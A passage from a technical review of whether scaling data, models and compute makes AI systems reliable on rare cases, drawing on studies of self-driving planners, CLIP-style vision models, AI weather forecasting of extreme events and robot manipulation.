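The training schedule may also have contributed to the flattening. To save compute, the team made fewer passes over the larger datasets. By their formula, the model went through the 16-hour set 20 times, the 4,096-hour set four times and the 8,192-hour set twice, so the last doubling of the data did not increase the total amount of training.

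Other projects have also found curves that bend, or no clear power law. *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) uses a power law with a floor for models that generate driving video. *STELLAR* (2026), which studies models that detect objects in 3D, reports no strong scaling law like those seen in language models and attributes this to imperfect automatic labels and repetitive driving data. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) offers another explanation, that a recorded path contains too little information to train a large model well. Its models benefited more from extra data when they also learned to predict how the scene would change.

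Baniodeh and colleagues likewise found that a floor improved the fit to all their measures. For the distance errors, a parabola fitted the points better than a power law did, and they warn that establishing a power law for these errors would take many more orders of magnitude of compute.

Their work also suggests that driving models need a lot of data for their size. At the same compute budget, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model. They suggest this may be because recordings consist mostly of uneventful driving, such as going straight, so a model needs more of them to learn less common behaviour. Observations of other road users could supply some of the extra data. Models trained only on the movements of surrounding road users still learned to predict the Waymo car's movements, and ten miles of observed driving helped as much as two to three miles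 of the car's own.

### Simulated driving is less predictable

Before testing their models in closed loop, Baniodeh and colleagues briefly fine-tuned each one to follow a route. During the tests, the model generated 128 possible plans every tenth of a second. The software picked one close to the others, with a bonus for progress, and carried out its first tenth of a second. The team adjusted the bonus to make all the models about equally assertive.

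The number of failed scenarios fell as compute grew, again roughly as a power law with a floor. But Baniodeh and colleagues report only the total, which includes both collisions and scenarios in which the model made much more or less progress than the human driver. A larger model could therefore reduce the total by matching the human's pace more closely, without causing fewer collisions. They also write that their range of compute budgets is too narrow to establish whether the closed-loop results follow a power law.

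Waymo's public summary, *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving*, makes much stronger claims than the technical report. The tests took place in simulation, but the summary presents the results as the first sign that more data and compute can improve real-world driving. It also says developers can begin to "know with certainty" that scaling will improve performance, a claim that does not appear in the technical report.

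NVIDIA's closed-loop test was simpler. Naumann and colleagues ran their models on two simulated stretches of highway, where the main task was to stay in the lane, and measured the average distance each drove before leaving the drivable area. This distance rose until the training set reached 256 hours, then levelled off at about 1 km, which takes 36 seconds at 100 km/h. A further 32-fold increase in data made no clear difference, although open-loop error kept falling. Using a larger planning module or altering the training images to look more like the simulator's also made no clear difference.

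Zheng and colleagues scored their models on safety, comfort, rule-following, efficiency and navigation. Efficiency and navigation scores rose steadily with more data, and rule-following scores rose unevenly. Safety and comfort improved quickly at first and then more slowly between 200,000 and 700,000 recordings. They suspect that once a model follows the human path closely, the remaining differences are small and seldom matter for safety, so further progress depends on which situations the data covers. Adding recordings of two situations that the models handled poorly reduced the open-loop error in those situations.

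The paper's first version, *Preliminary Investigation into Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024), reported a power law in its abstract without excluding closed-loop tests. The revised abstract adds that the power law does not hold in closed loop. The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because Zheng and colleagues plotted the safety score on a linear scale, where a power law in failures would also look like a slowdown. If each tenfold increase in data halved the failures, for example, a score could go from 80 to 90 to 95 to 97.5. The closed-loop test also used only 100 scenes, and the researchers acknowledge that its conditions differed from those of the open-loop test.

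### How an imitating model drifts

When an imitation model drives in closed loop, small errors can take it to positions that its training data hardly covers. Its next error is then likely to be larger and to take it even further from familiar positions, a problem engineers call compounding error.

A standard worst-case calculation shows how much recovering from mistakes can matter. Suppose a model plans ten times a second and, while in a familiar position, has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making a mistake at each step. A 30-second drive has 300 steps, so if the model recovers from each mistake at once, it makes 0.03 bad steps on average. If a mistake instead leaves it lost, so that every later step is also bad, the average is about 4.5, or 150 times as many. With an error probability of ε and T steps, the two averages are εT and about εT²/2.

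More recordings of good driving reduce ε but teach less about recovery, because careful drivers rarely need to recover. But compounding error cannot explain NVIDIA's plateau by itself. If ε kept falling as a power law, the number of bad steps would fall with the same exponent, though from a much higher starting point. A plateau also requires the model's small errors to stop shrinking, or the simulator to look unfamiliar to the model from the first frame. Either could have happened at NVIDIA, where open-loop error was close to its floor and the models had trained on real camera images.

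*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed measurements of this drift, from tests of six published driving models on 269 ordinary turns in three photorealistic simulators. Four of the models also had scores on NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark that judges short plans made from recorded positions. On NAVSIM's turns, 86% to 95% of their plans succeeded under a strict rule. When the same four models had to drive the turns themselves, they passed 9% to 68%, depending on the model and simulator, even under a looser rule. The average pass rate across all six models was 36%, while replays of the human drives passed 88% to 100%.

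Most of the failures had little to do with traffic. About one in ten was an at-fault collision with another vehicle. In most of the others, the car left the road, hit something beside the road, stalled or missed the turn. *Lao Siji* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a lane-keeping model before closed-loop training, with 2.5 to 3.8 times as many sideways failures as front collisions.

Gao and colleagues also observed the errors growing. When one model planned from the human driver's positions inside a junction, its planned position two seconds ahead was more than a metre from the human path in 2% to 3% of frames. When it planned from positions it had reached by itself, this rose to 12% of frames. Rotating the car by four degrees at the entrance to the junction made three models fail between a fifth and a third of the turns they otherwise passed, but only when the rotation was to one particular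 side. Shifting the car sideways by 5 cm had almost no effect.

They then did the reverse and rotated each plan to cancel the car's heading error. The typical correction was less than two degrees, but it rescued 36 of 71 failed turns. Rotations of the same size in a random direction rescued three.

Models also drift on straight roads, but they usually steer back before they fail. In one simulator, four of the models passed 87% to 91% of straight stretches but only 33% to 56% of turns.

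According to *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026), these weaknesses are built into imitation learning, and collecting more recordings does not remove them. The usual remedy is DAgger (dataset aggregation). The model drives in simulation, and an expert, often another program, works out what it should have done from each position it reached. The model then trains on those answers, so its training data includes the positions its own mistakes led to.

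Gao and colleagues applied DAgger to an open-source lane-keeping model that originally passed only 19% of turns in one simulator. Extra training on ordinary driving recordings raised this to 51%, and DAgger raised it to 76%, although the researchers changed only 5% of the model's parameters. The gains carried over to two simulators not used for training. Ordinary recordings therefore did help, at least for a model that had never learned to turn.

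Training a model to recover from deliberate errors was less successful. The model corrected 23 of the 27 errors that the researchers introduced, compared with 14 for a control model, but the training didn't improve its unaided turns. Compounding error explains many of these failures, but nobody yet knows exactly which data would prevent them.

Extra open-loop training can make a driving model worse. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that AutoVLA's pedestrian collision rate in closed-loop tests rose from 36% to 75% after additional open-loop training. Closed-loop training then reduced it to 12%. The tests concentrated on scenarios chosen to be difficult, so these rates don't measure how often the model would hit pedestrians on ordinary roads.

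### Why the three studies disagree

The results differ partly because the teams scaled different things. The exponents fitted by Baniodeh and colleagues imply that the best way to use 100 times as much compute is to train a model with 18 times as many parameters on only about eight times as many examples. Their closed-loop gains could therefore come largely from larger models. Naumann and colleagues did nearly the opposite, increasing the data 512-fold while less than doubling the size of the network. Failures could therefore fall in the first experiment and level off in the second without the two results contradicting each other.

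The simulators differ too. Waymo's models receive the same kind of list in simulation as in training, so unrealistic graphics can't affect them. NVIDIA's models were trained on real camera images but tested on computer-generated ones. Some of the models that Gao and colleagues tested had a "home" simulator, which their developers had used for training or for reporting results. These models passed 64% of turns in their home simulator and 36% in the other two. A plateau in one simulator may therefore be partly due to that simulator.

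Models that don't use images can also level off, so graphics are not the whole explanation. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained an imitation model on lists of road users from Waymo's public dataset. Its collisions and departures from the road fell with more data, approaching a plateau after about 20,000 nine-second scenes, or 50 hours of driving. A second model, trained on at most 10,000 scenes by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards and penalties), ended up with much lower collision rates. Both models drove in the same simulator, so the imitation model's plateau probably wasn't the lowest failure rate that the data and simulator allowed, although the two models also differed in design.

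The models' designs may also matter because NVIDIA's network produces only one path. When a driver could reasonably pass an obstacle on either side, a network trained to minimise the average distance between its path and the recorded ones may aim between the two sides. Waymo's model assigns probabilities to many small movements, and generating 128 plans gives the software several distinct options. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that working in fixed steps also hides some of the small imprecisions that would otherwise compound.

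The companies also used measures that behave differently. NVIDIA counted only departures from the drivable area, Li Auto used a score with a fixed maximum, and Waymo combined collisions with differences in progress. Waymo's training objective, imitating the human driver, is also part of its test, so the two are more likely to improve together.

Open-loop measures vary in how well they predict closed-loop results. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares published scores for different driving models. In earlier work, simple distance errors were not reliably related to closed-loop scores. NAVSIM's scores, which account for collisions and staying on the road, ranked the models in nearly the same order as a closed-loop benchmark, with a correlation of 0.90. This correlation was calculated from only eight models, so the true value could plausibly be as low as about 0.5.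 Even a high correlation is compatible with the results on turns, because a benchmark can rank models correctly and still greatly overstate how well they all drive.

The mismatch can also hide progress. *DriveFoundry* (2026) compares two generations of NVIDIA's Alpamayo driving model, with 9.8 billion and 34 billion parameters, both far larger than any model in the three scaling studies. Their open-loop errors were almost identical, but their results over 1,607 simulated scenarios differed clearly. The two generations may differ in more than size, so this isn't a clean test of scaling, but it does mean that a flat open-loop curve is weak evidence that driving has stopped improving.

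*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends testing every claim both on real recordings and in a simulator where other road users react. The three scaling studies all used different tests, so their results cannot be plotted on a single curve.

### How far the results reach into the tail

None of these experiments comes close to measuring failures as rare as a human driver's serious crashes. Driving in Waymo's training data averages 12.5 miles per hour, so a 30-second scenario covers about a tenth of a mile. At the human benchmark of one serious-injury crash per 4.8 million miles, such a crash would occur about once in 46 million scenarios. Closed-loop tests in this field typically use between a hundred and a few thousand scenarios, which is enough to measure a fall in failures from 30% to 3% but far too few to measure a rate near one in 46 million.

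Researchers try to shorten the distance by building benchmarks out of unusual scenes, but many of these scenes are only moderately rare. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) introduces a dataset of 1,000 nine-second "long-tail" scenarios. These include overtaking, changing lanes, and driving at night, which qualifies because 88% of the scenarios take place in daylight. *nuReasoning* (2026) selects more strictly, with 20,000 clips that experts confirmed as significant, but its mix of events deliberately differs from that of normal driving. Researchers can't convert a score on such a benchmark into failures per mile unless they know how often each kind of scene occurs on the road.

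These benchmarks can still show whether the usual measures reflect danger. In *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) took 151 difficult scenes from another Waymo dataset and asked annotators whether a model's planned path added any threat that the expert driver's path did not. Of two leading models, Poutine had a smaller average distance error than RAP (2.44 metres against 2.62), but annotators found added threats in 65% of scenes for Poutine and 51% for RAP.

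Sun and colleagues told annotators to flag every plausible extra risk, so those percentages are not crash rates. They also tested their own reconstruction of Poutine because its developers had not released the original. Still, the ranking is a reason for caution about using distance error to predict rare failures. Larger errors tended to go with more threats within a single model, but the relationship was weaker across different models.

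A rising average can also hide a decline in the hardest cases. Rowe and colleagues trained a model through self-play, in which copies of the model control every vehicle in a simulation, which keeps creating new interactions. Driving improved with more self-play, and the final model scored 38.5 on a photorealistic benchmark, compared with 35.7 for a model of the same design trained on human driving. Nearly all of the gain came from medium-difficulty scenarios, where the score rose from 34.6 to 51.9. In the "extreme" scenarios, it fell from 32.5 to 21.6. Because self-play replaced the human training data, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scale, but a scaling law fitted to the average would not have shown the decline.

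To investigate why rare failures happen, Jeon and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read a model's predictions of where other vehicles would go from its internal activity. With more data, the imitation model became better at ignoring distant cars. But in near-collisions, the classifiers could read the dangerous vehicle's position only when it was too late to be of much use. The driving models also did worse when the researchers removed random vehicles from the scene, which should have made driving easier. The models apparently depended partly on surrounding traffic as a cue, much like the hypothetical model that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe.

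Some evidence suggests that larger datasets help with situations a model has never seen. Zheng and colleagues removed two types of scene from the training data: steering around an obstacle on a highway and waiting to turn. When trained on 50,000 recordings, the model made clearly larger errors in these scenes than in similar scenes it had trained on. With 2 million, the gap nearly closed, and the model did better with the highway obstacle than in some familiar scenes. It had learned about high speeds and obstacles separately and could combine the two.

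That supports the hope that models can apply what they learn in one situation to others instead of memorising each one. But both scenes were new combinations of familiar things, and the test was open-loop, so the model's steering had no effect on what happened next.

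## Do larger vision models and datasets help with rare or unseen cases?

A model's performance on unfamiliar things is easier to measure in perception, the part of a driving system that recognises what is around the car. Researchers can count how often an object appears in the training images and compare that with how often the model recognises it. In some fields they can also remove certain cases from the training data and then test the model on them.

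The evidence suggests that the benefit of scale depends on how much of an unusual case the training data contains. Scale seems to help slowly with cases that are rare but seen, such as a kangaroo on the road when the data has a few recordings of one. It also seems to help with recombined cases if the data is varied enough. A sofa on a motorway at night is a recombined case if the data includes sofas, motorways and darkness, but never all three together. Scale seems to do little for wholly new cases, such as rain far heavier than in any recording, unless the larger dataset happens to include something like them.

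### How often the model has seen something

In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024), Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues compared how often 4,029 concepts appeared in training data with how well models handled them. They studied 24 image generators and ten versions of CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. To count a concept, they searched the captions for its name, ran tagging software on the images, and kept only the image-caption pairs in which both methods found it. They then tested whether CLIP could pick the right name for a new image without extra training for that test, a task known as zero-shot classification.

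Accuracy rose roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of a concept's frequency f:

accuracy = a + b log₁₀ f

Every tenfold increase in examples therefore adds the same number of percentage points, b, to accuracy. If b is 10 and a model recognises a concept 40% of the time after 1,000 examples, it needs 10,000 examples to reach 50%, 100,000 to reach 60%, and 10 million to reach 80%. This is what Udandarao and colleagues mean by exponential data for linear gains.

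The pattern held when they removed the 50 million of 200 million training images that were most similar to the test images, and again on entirely synthetic data. They also found mostly the same concepts were rare in every dataset, so adding another large web dataset does little to fill the gaps. When they built a new test from rare concepts, models did markedly worse on it, even those trained on a billion images or more.

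The formula can't hold all the way to high reliability, because accuracy can't exceed 100%. Suppose ten times as many examples cut the error on some concept from 60% to 50%. If the straight line continued, another 32,000-fold increase would bring the error down to 5%, and reaching 0.5% would then take less than three times as much data. A power law through the same two points has an exponent of about 0.08 and would need another four-trillion-fold increase to get from 50% to 5%. The two curves are nearly identical between 60% and 50%, so results in that range are very little help in estimating how many examples a highly reliable system would need.

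The result is also a comparison between concepts, averaged over groups of similar frequency. Common things may be easier to recognise for other reasons, such as having a more uniform appearance. Doubling a dataset doubles the frequency of every concept, so if the formula holds as a dataset grows, accuracy rises by the same number of points for each. The gap between common and rare concepts then stays the same until accuracy on the common ones can rise no further.

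Later results from Google DeepMind are consistent with this. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) found that at 100 billion examples, performance on many common Western-centric benchmarks had nearly stopped improving. Performance still improved substantially on tests of cultural diversity, which depend on rarer concepts, and on languages with little training data. Judged only by the common benchmarks, the extra data would have seemed nearly useless. Wang and colleagues also warn that filters meant to improve a dataset's quality can reduce its diversity.

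None of these tests involved road scenes, where the job is harder. CLIP receives an image and a list of possible names, but a car must first detect the object, perhaps at a distance or in fog. STELLAR, the study of 3D road-object detectors, found no strong scaling law even for detection in general, so the web-image results may not carry over to road scenes.

### Larger networks and the hardest classes

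A larger network can also improve without any more data. Alnemari, Qureshi and Begrazadah (2026), in *Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime*, trained small image classifiers of different sizes on CIFAR-100, a standard set of tiny images in 100 classes. Their plain convolutional network grew from 22,000 to 4.7 million parameters, with these results:

| | Accuracy, smallest network | Accuracy, largest network | Error divided by |
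|---|---|---|---|
| All classes | 41.7% | 75.3% | 2.4 |
| Five hardest classes | 10.2% | 52.6% | 1.9 |
| Five easiest classes | 78.3% | 94.0% | 3.6 |

The hardest classes gained 42 percentage points, compared with 34 overall and 16 for the easiest. The average therefore understated the improvement in the classes that the smallest network could barely recognize. Alnemari and colleagues conclude that shrinking a model to fit on a cheap chip reduces performance on the hardest classes first.

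Error fell by a factor of 3.6 in the easiest classes but only 1.9 in the hardest, so the order reverses when improvement is counted in nines. Over this 216-fold increase in parameters, the exponents are roughly 0.24 and 0.12. If those exponents held, one more nine, a tenfold cut in error, would take about 15,000 times as many parameters for the easiest classes and about 260 million times as many for the hardest. Each exponent is estimated from only two points, and picking out the best and worst five of 100 classes exaggerates the difference between them a little. Still, the results show that a class can narrow its accuracy gap with other classes even when its error falls by a smaller factor than theirs.

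The paper refers to "rare classes" when it discusses deployment, but every class in CIFAR-100 has 500 training images. The hard classes are hard because they look like others, such as boys and girls or maples and oaks. The experiment shows that extra capacity helps a network separate similar classes when it has plenty of examples of each, but not whether it helps when a class has only three.

The gains from extra capacity are also limited. Enlarging a second design, MobileNetV2, from 9 million to 20 million parameters raised average accuracy by only 0.14 points and accuracy in the five hardest classes by 0.9 points.

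The larger networks also made some different mistakes. Alnemari and colleagues divided the number of images that both the smallest and largest plain networks got wrong by the number that at least one got wrong, and found a ratio of 0.35. If the largest network had made no new mistakes, the ratio would have been 0.42. By these figures, the largest network misclassified about 8% of the images that the smallest got right. Some of that is chance, since retraining the same network from a different random start also changes which images it gets wrong. Even so, a developer who replaces a model with a larger one can't assume that the new model will handle everything the old one did.

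### New combinations of familiar things

A stop sign and a snowstorm may both be common in a dataset and still hardly ever appear together. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) separates these two kinds of frequency with a standard measure, pointwise mutual information:

PMI = log [p(A and B) / (p(A) × p(B))]

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is zero when A and B appear together as often as chance would predict. If each appears in 1% of images, chance would put them together in one image in 10,000. If they appear together in only one in a million, the pairing is 100 times rarer than expected and the PMI is well below zero. Comparing a model's accuracy on the highest and lowest 5% of PMI values gives an estimate of how much accuracy it loses when familiar things appear in unusual combinations.

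More training data can help a model recognise a combination of objects that the data doesn't contain. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) tests CLIP on images whose objects all occur in the training data, but never together. How often the objects occurred separately predicted how well CLIP did on the combination, consistently across model designs, model sizes and amounts of data. Seeing more sofas and more motorways should therefore help a model recognise a sofa on a motorway, at least when the task is to match an image with a caption.

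But more data may not help if it repeats the same few combinations. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) varied the amount of data separately from the number of concepts and the share of possible combinations that the data covered. They found that diversity, rather than the amount of data, drove success on new combinations. With enough diversity, a model learned to represent a combination as a sum of parts, so its internal code for a red car was close to a code for "red" plus a code for "car".

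A model that represents a combination as the sum of its parts can learn from far less data. With 100 objects and 100 backgrounds, it has about 200 parts to learn, while a model that learns every pair separately has 10,000 pairs to learn. Uselis and colleagues prove that if a model's representations are perfectly additive, it can handle all the combinations after training on a few of them. The existing models they tested, including CLIP, did better than chance on new combinations but far from perfectly, which suggests that they have only part of this additive structure.

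These results fit the Li Auto experiment, in which a driving model trained on 2 million recordings handled obstacles on highways almost as well as familiar scenes, although its training data included no highway obstacles. But the sum-of-parts code works only if the parts mean the same thing in a new combination. A model that has learned to recognise people partly by their upright posture won't represent a person lying in the road as just "person" plus "road".

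### Removing the strongest storms

Weather forecasting offers a cleaner test of unseen cases. Most AI weather models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's past weather. Researchers can delete the most extreme events from it, train a model on the rest and see whether it can predict such events.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, did this with a model called FourCastNet. They removed from the training data every moment between 1979 and 2015 when sea-level pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. Stronger cyclones have lower pressure at their centres, so this removed roughly all tropical cyclones of Category 3 and above. Because it also removed a quarter of the data, they trained a control model on data with a random quarter removed but the strong cyclones kept. They tested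 both models, and a third trained on all the data, on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

The control did about as well as the model trained on everything. Both forecast the cyclones' growth fairly well but underestimated its strength. The model with only weak cyclones in its training data followed the first day of growth, but its forecasts then levelled off and barely went below 980 hectopascals, whereas the real cyclones went below 970. When a forecast started from a cyclone that was already strong, this model predicted that it would weaken towards the range in the training data.

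Ordinary tests would not have revealed the problem. The model was as accurate as the others on everyday weather and weak cyclones, and it predicted the paths of strong cyclones about equally well, because common large-scale winds steer them. It failed only at predicting their strength, and a forecaster would have seen a confident prediction of a moderate storm, with no sign that anything was wrong.

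Sun and colleagues then removed strong cyclones from the training data for only one ocean basin, either the North Atlantic or the Western Pacific. These models forecast strong cyclones in the missing basin much better than the model trained without any, though usually not as well as the model trained on everything. Training on strong storms outside the tropics, which reach equally low pressures, had not helped. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the storms' different energy sources, since a tropical cyclone gets its energy from condensing water vapour and the other storms get theirs mostly from temperature differences between air masses.

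The same distinction explains a successful forecast of the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024. Rain around the city peaked at 60 mm in 12 hours, almost twice the 33 mm maximum for that area in the training data. Two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, still predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead. The leading physics-based model also forecast the storm well. In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (2026), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues argue that the AI models had learned from equally heavy rain in similar storms elsewhere. They call this translocation, as opposed to extrapolation from weaker storms in the same place.

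To test the idea, they trained GraphCast further on data altered so that similar storms outside Dubai never produced more than 30 mm of rain in 12 hours. Its rainfall forecast for Dubai fell to just above 30 mm, while its wind and pressure forecasts stayed accurate. This test is weaker than the cyclone experiment because the altered data, besides leaving out heavy rain, falsely taught GraphCast that such storms stop at 30 mm. But the result fits that of the cyclone experiment, which used no falsified data.

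A model can also underpredict an extreme event even after training on a stronger one. GraphCast's training data included a storm with 126 mm of rain in 12 hours. For five later storms of the same type with about 90 to 100 mm, its five-day forecasts peaked at only 30 to 60 mm. Sun and colleagues attribute this partly to the rarity of such storms and partly to smoothing, since neural networks tend to learn broad patterns better than small, sharp ones. Training on more of these storms would address the rarity but not necessarily the smoothing.

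### Can AI models forecast record-breaking weather?

If AI weather models can't extrapolate, they should do badly on record-breaking weather, and one large comparison found that they did. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested three leading AI models on heat, cold and wind beyond anything in ERA5 for the same place and month between 1979 and 2017. Most of the AI models had beaten HRES, the main European physics-based model, on average temperature, and all had beaten it on wind. But HRES was better on records at nearly every forecast length. The AI models' errors also grew almost in proportion to how far the weather exceeded the previous record, as if their predictions had a soft cap.

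Part of that gap arises because these AI models are trained to minimise squared error, so each prediction is close to the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow is equally likely to reach 30°C or 40°C, and the record is 38°C. Predicting 35°C minimises the expected squared error, but a model that does so will miss the record if it is broken. HRES instead produces one physically possible outcome, so it might predict 40°C and be right.

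Scoring only the days when a record was broken favours HRES, because its false alarms on other days don't count. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this in a common test. Zhongwei Zhang, who led the earlier comparison, is a co-author. The AI models mostly erred by missing records and HRES by raising false alarms. HRES tended to score better when only actual records counted, while the AI models generally did better on scores that covered every day. One of those scores can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss, which is a poor fit for flood or heat warnings because a missed event can do more harm than a false alarm.

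Most of the difference in scores came from biased forecasts, which statistical correction can remove, rather than from a poorer ability to tell which days were dangerous. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) found that, after such a correction, AI forecasts were more informative than physics-based ones in most settings, even at record-breaking thresholds. This result describes potential skill, though, and forecasters can only use the skill the system already has.

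A fairer comparison uses ensembles, sets of forecasts that cover a range of possible outcomes. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two AI ensembles with the European physics-based ensemble on heat in 2022. Between 39% and 45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 21% for the AI ensembles. A simple statistical correction reduced the physics-based figure to between 9% and 16%, but the AI ensembles still gave better probabilities.

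The size of the AI ensembles' advantage depends on which data are treated as the truth. Wessel and colleagues used the European centre's own analysis for their main results. The AI ensembles had no consistent lead when judged against ERA5. They did lead when judged against weather stations, but about half of the heat records at those stations were still hotter than anything in the AI ensembles.

This success doesn't contradict the cyclone experiment. A record here means a temperature that is new for one place in one month at one hour. The training data has plenty of hotter days from other places and seasons, so many of these records are probably more like the Dubai storm than like a Category 5 cyclone for a model trained only on weaker ones. Heat also spreads smoothly over large areas, unlike a cyclone's strongest winds, which are concentrated in a small area.

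*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested one of the same AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2, under its research name, FGN. It forecast a cyclone's position better than the physics-based ensemble did for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025. But it tended to underestimate the storms' peak winds, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference on average. Position can also be difficult to forecast when the path is unusual. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that the AI model Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone paths better than physics-based models overall, but worse for the rare cyclones that turned suddenly.

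AI models need not always forecast winds that are too weak. WeatherNext Cyclones trains on a global database of past cyclones as well as general weather data. Its developers report in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* that, for cyclones from 2023 to 2025, its forecasts of path, strength and size were on average at least a day ahead of those from leading operational models. It added training data about cyclones while using a far coarser resolution than regional models do.

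For a fleet of cars, translocation would mean that recordings of black ice in one city help in another that has never had any, since tyres lose grip on ice in the same way everywhere. Recordings of damp roads would not be a substitute. The behaviour of pedestrians and drivers varies more between cities, so knowledge about it may transfer less well.

Driving more miles helps in one way, by giving a rare event more chances to occur. If something happens once in 100 million miles, a dataset the size of Waymo's 5.6 million miles has about a 5% chance of including it. A dataset 100 times larger would almost certainly include it, with five or six examples on average. The event would no longer be unseen, but the model would have to learn it from those few examples.

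## Does robot manipulation become reliable with more data?

Robot manipulation means grasping, moving and assembling objects. Robots fail at it so often that researchers can count the failures directly instead of inferring them from prediction errors. More varied training data clearly reduces failures, but the lowest failure rates developers have measured are around one in 100 to one in 200 attempts, on tasks they chose and tested themselves.

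### How handling objects differs from driving

A car with sensors produces training data whenever somebody drives it, but a robot arm usually produces data only when a person operates it by remote control to collect it. *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* (Sartor and Thompson, 2024) points out that this method yields less than 24 hours of data per robot per day, and that the variety of robots, surroundings and tasks makes good data expensive.

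Drivers try to avoid contact, but a robot has to touch things to do its job, and small errors matter when it does. For example, a gripper slightly out of position will fail to pick up a computer mouse because the mouse is so flat. Many jobs also require dozens of such steps in a row.

On the other hand, most manipulation failures do little harm. A robot that drops a towel can often pick it up again, and its developers can let it fail thousands of times to collect training data, which driverless-car companies could not do with crashes.

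### New rooms and new objects

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Lin et al., 2024) reports one of the largest scaling experiments on real robots. Lin and colleagues carried a hand-held gripper into many rooms and recorded over 40,000 demonstrations of four tasks: pouring from a bottle, placing a computer mouse on its pad, folding a towel and unplugging a charger. They trained a separate model for each task by imitation learning and ran more than 15,000 tests on real robots.

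For the pouring and mouse tasks, the researchers varied the number of rooms, objects and demonstrations separately, using up to 32 rooms with a different object in each. They then tested the models in eight new rooms, with two new objects in each. Testers gave each step of a task up to three points without knowing which model they were watching, and the final score was the share of available points earned.

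The gap between this score and a perfect 1 fell roughly as a power law in the number of rooms and objects. According to Sartor and Thompson, the exponents ranged from 0.45 to 0.84. At those rates, cutting the gap tenfold takes 15 to 175 times as many rooms or objects. Li Auto's driving exponent of 0.188 was much lower, but it describes prediction error, not task performance.

Repeating the task in the same rooms soon stopped helping. With 8, 16 and 32 pairs of room and object, performance levelled off at 400, 800 and 1,600 demonstrations, or 50 per pair. Hutter's memorising learner similarly gains nothing from a situation it has already seen. In the image experiments, too, diversity mattered more than volume.

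With data from 32 pairs, the models succeeded in 85% to 92.5% of attempts, depending on the task. Four people collected all the data for the towel and charger tasks in one afternoon, so moderate reliability in unfamiliar rooms took surprisingly little work to achieve.

High reliability would take much more data. Lin and colleagues predict from their fitted curve that the mouse task would need 1,191 pairs to reach a score of 0.99. At 50 demonstrations per pair, that is about 60,000 demonstrations, 1.5 times as many as in the entire study. They did not test the prediction, and the curve has only six points, too few to estimate a floor on the error. If there is a floor near 0.01, even 1,191 pairs would not be enough.

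The score also gives partial credit, so a score of 0.99 doesn't mean 99% success. Towel folding had the highest average score of the four tasks (0.95) but the second-lowest success rate (87.5%). Unplugging the charger had the lowest average score (0.89) but the second-highest success rate (90%). An exponent fitted to the score may therefore not apply to the failure rate.

Sartor and Thompson reviewed 327 papers to look for scaling laws across the field. They found that only 13% included any scaling study, and fitted a separate power law to each study with at least three data points. They conclude that robot performance improves with data, model size and compute, and does so notably faster than performance on language tasks.

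The evidence for that conclusion is weak. A power law with a floor has three adjustable numbers, so it can usually fit three points exactly even if the underlying relationship isn't a power law. All 24 compute studies came from a single paper. The language exponents listed for comparison are Kaplan's, which describe the whole loss, including the floor, and so make language models appear to improve more slowly.

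### Prediction error and task success

Robot developers have since trained models on far larger datasets, often by recording people instead of robots. The company Generalist collects data from devices that people wear while they work with their hands. Its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (2025) describes a model pretrained on 270,000 hours of such data. Pretraining is the broad training that comes before a model is trained on a particular task.

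More pretraining lowered the model's error in predicting the next action on all 16 sets of tasks that Generalist measured, and the error followed a power law with no floor. Models with 1 billion parameters soon stopped benefiting from more data, while those with 6 billion and 7 billion kept improving. Xiaomi (2026) likewise reports steadily falling prediction error for a model trained on 100,000 hours of data.

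These are open-loop results. Generalist also ran blind comparisons on real robots, in which more pretraining led to more successful tasks, but it fitted its power law to prediction error rather than task success. The power law can therefore estimate how much data is needed to reach a given prediction error, but not how much would halve the number of dropped parts.

Lin and colleagues found that a model with lower prediction error can perform worse on the real task. They compared retraining a whole vision network with a method that uses less compute and adjusts a small number of added weights. The second method had 18% lower prediction error but scored 0.72 on the real pouring task, compared with 0.90 for full retraining. In other experiments the two measures agreed closely, and the researchers could find no pattern in the exceptions.

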